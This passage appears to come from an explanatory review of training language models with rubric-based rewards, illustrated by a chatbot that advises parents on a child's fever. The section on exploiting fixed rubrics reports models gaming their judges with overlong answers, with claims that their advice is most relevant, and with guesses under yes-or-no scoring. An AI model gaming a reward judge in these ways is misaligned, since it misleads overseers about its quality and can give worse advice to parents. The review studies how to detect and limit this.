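Both rubric scores use human-written criteria as the standard, which favours a model trained on such criteria. AlpacaEval does not use those criteria, and the model trained on human-written rubrics still scored almost seven points higher there. But that advantage disappeared after adjusting for the judge's bias toward long answers, so training on human-written rubrics seems to have lengthened the answers and perhaps done little else to raise the score on that test. Current models probably write better rubrics than o3-mini did, so the gap on the other measures may now be smaller.

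### Agreement among models in place of experts

If several experts agree on a criterion, a developer has some reason to trust it. *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to language models. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each propose 20 to 30 criteria for a medical question without seeing the others' lists. Another model removes errors, groups criteria that mean the same thing, and keeps only those that all three proposed.

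Requiring all three models to agree should filter out one model's random mistakes, but it discards any criterion that only one model proposed, which a Delphi panel would at least have rated. It also cannot recover a criterion that all three models omitted. In the study of dietitians, for example, none of the five models wrote a nutrition criterion that required the answer to ask a question.

Two medical experts rated 99.3% of these agreed criteria as clinically relevant, compared with 86% to 87% of a single model's. They did not know which criteria were which. The difference is clear, although the study covered only 17 questions. The experts did not say what criteria were missing from the lists.

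The effect on training was less consistent. The table gives scores on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult part of HealthBench, and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions.

| Training | HealthBench-Hard | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 | 87.3 |
| One model's criteria | 23.6–26.0 | 80.6–82.8 |
| Criteria that all three models proposed | 32.7 | 45.3 |
| The same, with deductions for false statements | 36.4 | 44.4 |
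| The same, with comparisons to break ties | 39.0 | 74.7 |

Training on the agreed criteria improved medical answers but coincided with a collapse in the model's ability to follow instructions. Most of that ability returned in a version that added tie-breaking. When all eight answers to a question had the same score, a judge compared them in pairs and favoured the winners. This changed the training signal for only 90 of roughly 15,500 groups of answers, so it would be surprising if it caused the 30-point recovery on IFEval. Each version was trained only once, so an unstable run may explain both the collapse and the recovery.

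The results from Zhu and colleagues suggest that three models write better medical criteria than one. Because the team did not train a version on physicians' criteria, the results do not show how either approach compares with a panel of physicians.

### When clearer wording only helps the judges agree

Developers often use several judges and treat disagreement between them as a sign that a criterion is vague. Rewording the criterion until the judges agree requires no experts. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether it also brings the judges' judgments closer to people's.

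They used five judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on three datasets that people had already graded. After splitting each rubric into small parts, they found the parts on which the judges disagreed most, and a language model reworded them. For comparison, the same model reworded an equal number of other parts. On SummEval, a collection of news summaries that experts had rated, the results were:

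| Rubric | Agreement among judges (Krippendorff's alpha) | Agreement with experts (Kendall's tau) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| Most disputed parts reworded | 0.646 | 0.494 |
| Other parts reworded | 0.572 | 0.516 |

Kendall's tau measures how similarly two sets of scores rank the same items, with 1 meaning an identical order. Rewording the disputed parts clearly made the judges agree more with one another. Their agreement with the experts barely changed (95% interval for the change −0.037 to +0.021), so a small improvement is possible, but there is no evidence of one.

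The increase did not replicate on the other datasets. On conversations about general topics, the judges' agreement rose by only 0.027, less than the 0.05 minimum that Han and Kim had set in advance for an effect. On HealthBench it did not rise at all, though the rewording affected only 15% of the graded items. The evidence for the finding therefore comes mainly from news summaries, but the explanation for it applies more widely.

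A model that rewords a vague criterion has to choose one of its possible meanings, and without the experts' verdicts it can only guess. Suppose the fever rubric requires advice for a child who "seems unwell", and the model rewords this as "has a temperature above 39 °C". Judges will apply the new wording consistently, but they will wrongly exclude the quiet boy the emergency physician was worried about, whose temperature had fallen to 38.2 °C. Han and Kim suggest using judges' disagreement to find unclear criteria, and a small set of human verdicts to decide what those criteria should mean.

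Judges can also misapply a clear criterion. One HealthBench criterion passes an answer only if it does not ask the user for more information. In a preliminary check, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that an answer broke this rule, then returned "met". The fever panel's criterion "gives no dose until the parent has supplied the child's weight" is also worded negatively, so the physicians should test it on obvious cases before training starts.

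### Noise from an inconsistent judge

Scores can vary between runs of the same judge as well as between judges. When GPT-6 Astra graded 100 answers to finance and law questions four times each, the total score changed for 24 of them. In training, a random difference between two scores looks the same as a real difference between two answers.

Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RAR²*, tell the two apart by having the judge apply every criterion to every answer five times. For the four fever replies, two criteria might give these results:

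| Times passed out of five | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the signs that mean the child needs a doctor now | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Has a reassuring tone | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

If the judge had read each reply only once, both criteria could have produced the same pattern of pass, fail, pass, fail. The repeated verdicts show that the replies really do differ on the warning signs, while the verdicts on tone look like coin tosses. The method compares these two kinds of variation:

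reliability = stable variance between replies ÷ (stable variance between replies + judge noise ÷ number of readings)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula again, with repeated readings by one judge in place of several physicians. For each group of answers, the training run drops a criterion unless there is at least a 55% probability that its reliability is one half or more. The exceptions are the criteria with the largest weights and those with too little evidence to decide, which are always kept.

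Compared with the method from *Rubrics as Rewards*, the filter raised average scores by 3.1 points for a small Qwen model and 3.7 for a larger one. The unfiltered version also averaged five verdicts, so the extra verdicts alone do not explain the gain. On HealthBench, the small model scored 49.7 with the filter and 46.2 without it. Dropping the same share of criteria at random reduced the score to 43.1. A stricter filter, which removed about a quarter of the criteria, reduced it to 44.6, so setting the threshold too high can be worse than not filtering at all.

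The best evidence comes from experts who compared answers without seeing rubric scores or knowing which model wrote them. They preferred the filtered model's answer to 72 of 100 health questions and the unfiltered model's to nine. Yin and colleagues also report that the filtered verdicts agreed with experts more than 95% of the time, but that figure is less convincing because experts could label a verdict "drop" when checking the filtered method and only "pass" or "fail" when checking the other. With one judge, wrong passes and fails fell from 27.8% of all items to 1.8%, although the filter dropped only about 15%. Even if every dropped item had been an error, errors on nearly 13% of all items would have remained.

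A consistent verdict can still be wrong. When Yin and colleagues removed the randomness from the judge's output, its verdicts became more stable but agreed with experts over 15% less often than those of the same judge with more reasoning. A filter like this one also doesn't distinguish unreliable criteria that are unimportant from those that are just badly worded. The physicians should see the criteria it drops, because some may need rewording.

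### How models exploit a fixed rubric

A model can exploit even a consistent judge with clear criteria. A rubric describes the good answers that experts could imagine, but training searches through many answers they didn't foresee. Such a search produced the 11,000-character reply about a baby's fever. Rezaei and colleagues cite another case, in which a model learned to say that its advice was the most relevant, and this often persuaded the judge.

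Yes-or-no scoring can encourage guessing. A reply that omits the dose and a reply that gives a wrong dose both fail a criterion on dosing, so the model loses nothing by guessing. Zhu and colleagues therefore give 1 point for correct content, 0 for missing content and −1 for a false statement. Their models trained with yes-or-no scoring earned higher rewards in training but did worse on medical tests, which they interpret as exploitation. Deductions would lower rewards in any case, so the difference in rewards is weak evidence of this. Better evidence is that their final model, trained with deductions, wrote the shortest answers of all the versions.

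Rezaei and colleagues respond to exploitation by adding criteria during training. For each question, their method compares eight pairs of answers, each with one answer from the current model and one from an earlier version. A language model looks for differences that the rubric does not cover and turns them into new weighted criteria. After it removes duplicates, about eight remain, and the judge applies them alongside the human-written ones. Some new criteria reward evidence or practicality, while others penalise answers that list too many things.

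They also give a mathematical reason to expect an improvement. If an answer's true quality is a weighted sum of criteria, some written and some missing, then:

error in the model's update ≤ how sensitive the model is to updates × total weight of the missing criteria

The bound fits the physicians' likely view that leaving out a tip about fluids can do little damage, while leaving out the child's weight can do a lot. However, the bound assumes that quality is a sum, and experts often care about combinations, such as a fever together with a refusal to drink.

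Adding criteria raised the share of AlpacaEval comparisons won from 46.4% to 55.0%. After the adjustment for length, the share rose only from 28.0% to 30.4%, so longer answers again account for much of the gain. Scores on the human-written rubrics rose by about two points.

No domain expert checks the new criteria before the model trains on them. In the fever case, if recent replies contain more questions, a language model might add a penalty for "unnecessary questions", which would undo the criterion on the child's weight. The physicians could not review every addition, but they could read the most frequent ones between training runs and reject any that conflict with their own criteria.

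### Training on feedback in words

Experts could also correct the judge during training, rather than correcting the rubric. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) studied how much expert feedback this would take. In their setup, a weaker model grades the answers, and its grades serve as the reward. An expert occasionally writes detailed assessments of new answers, which the researchers use to improve the grader before training continues.

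The "expert" was a stronger Claude model, so the researchers could measure what training on its scores alone could achieve. That training took on the order of 100,000 graded answers, and they defined the resulting improvement as 100%. They then tried cheaper graders on two tasks, one in which Qwen3-8B wrote short stories and one in which Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for AI safety experiments.

| Grader | Stories | Experiment plans |
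|---|---|---|
| Weaker model with a plain grading prompt | 8% | 39% |
| Weaker model with a rubric based on the expert's feedback | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert assessments | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Weaker model trained on the expert's written assessments | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer; 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

A rubric helped a great deal on the stories but did no better than the plain prompt on the experiment plans. Ye and Benton suggest that more capable graders may need less explicit guidance. Updating the rubric also stopped helping after the first round. Training the grader on the expert's full assessments worked much better, perhaps because the assessments contained reasons that nobody had turned into criteria.

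The expert's written feedback mattered more than the scores. A grader that learned only from the scores became unreliable within 200 training steps of each update, even with as much data as the most successful version. A grader that learned only from the written feedback did about as well as one that learned from both. If the fever project can ask its physicians for only one thing, a few sentences on what is wrong with an answer will probably be more useful than a grade.

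Even the reduced number of assessments would be a lot for people to make. The rubric for stories needed about 3,000, which would take physicians 500 hours at ten minutes each. Each version of the rubric drew on only ten assessments. Most of the others were used to choose between versions and check whether the model had begun to exploit the grader, so a project should budget for monitoring as well as for writing criteria. A single Claude model is also a more consistent expert than six physicians who disagree about when to give a dose.

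### What a high score means for oversight

A high score shows only that an answer met the stated criteria as the judge interpreted them. The physicians might interpret them differently, and the score doesn't measure preferences that the criteria left out. Where two criteria conflict, the score may also reflect a trade-off that the judge made and no expert approved.

Agreement between the judge and the experts before training offers only limited reassurance, because training changes the answers the judge has to grade. Ye and Benton found that the weaker grader's scores matched the expert's less and less closely during training. In some later rounds, the two still tended to favour the same answers even as the expert's scores for the model fell. An overseer should therefore ask for a comparison of the judge with experts on the finished model's answers.

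If the same judge supplied both the reward and the final score, the model may have learned that judge's mistakes, and the score would count them as improvements.

| Study | Judge in training | Judge in the main rubric test | Check that does not use a rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3.7-Plus or Qwen3.6-35B | Qwen3-Max | Exams and mathematics problems |
| Yin and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-120b | Experts' blind choices between 200 pairs of answers |
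| Rezaei and colleagues | GPT-4.1-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Science and mathematics questions, model judges' preferences |
| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1 | Medical exams and other tests |

A judge from another company is a better safeguard than one from the same family, but different models can share a bias toward long or confident answers. Of these checks, only the experts' blind choices directly measure whether professionals prefer the trained model's answers.

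For the fever chatbot, the physicians could set aside a few of their criteria before training and use them only for testing. If the score rises on the training criteria but not on the reserved ones, the model has probably learned to satisfy the rubric more than to advise parents well. The physicians should also read some of the highest-scoring replies, since replies that exploit the rubric are likely to be among them.
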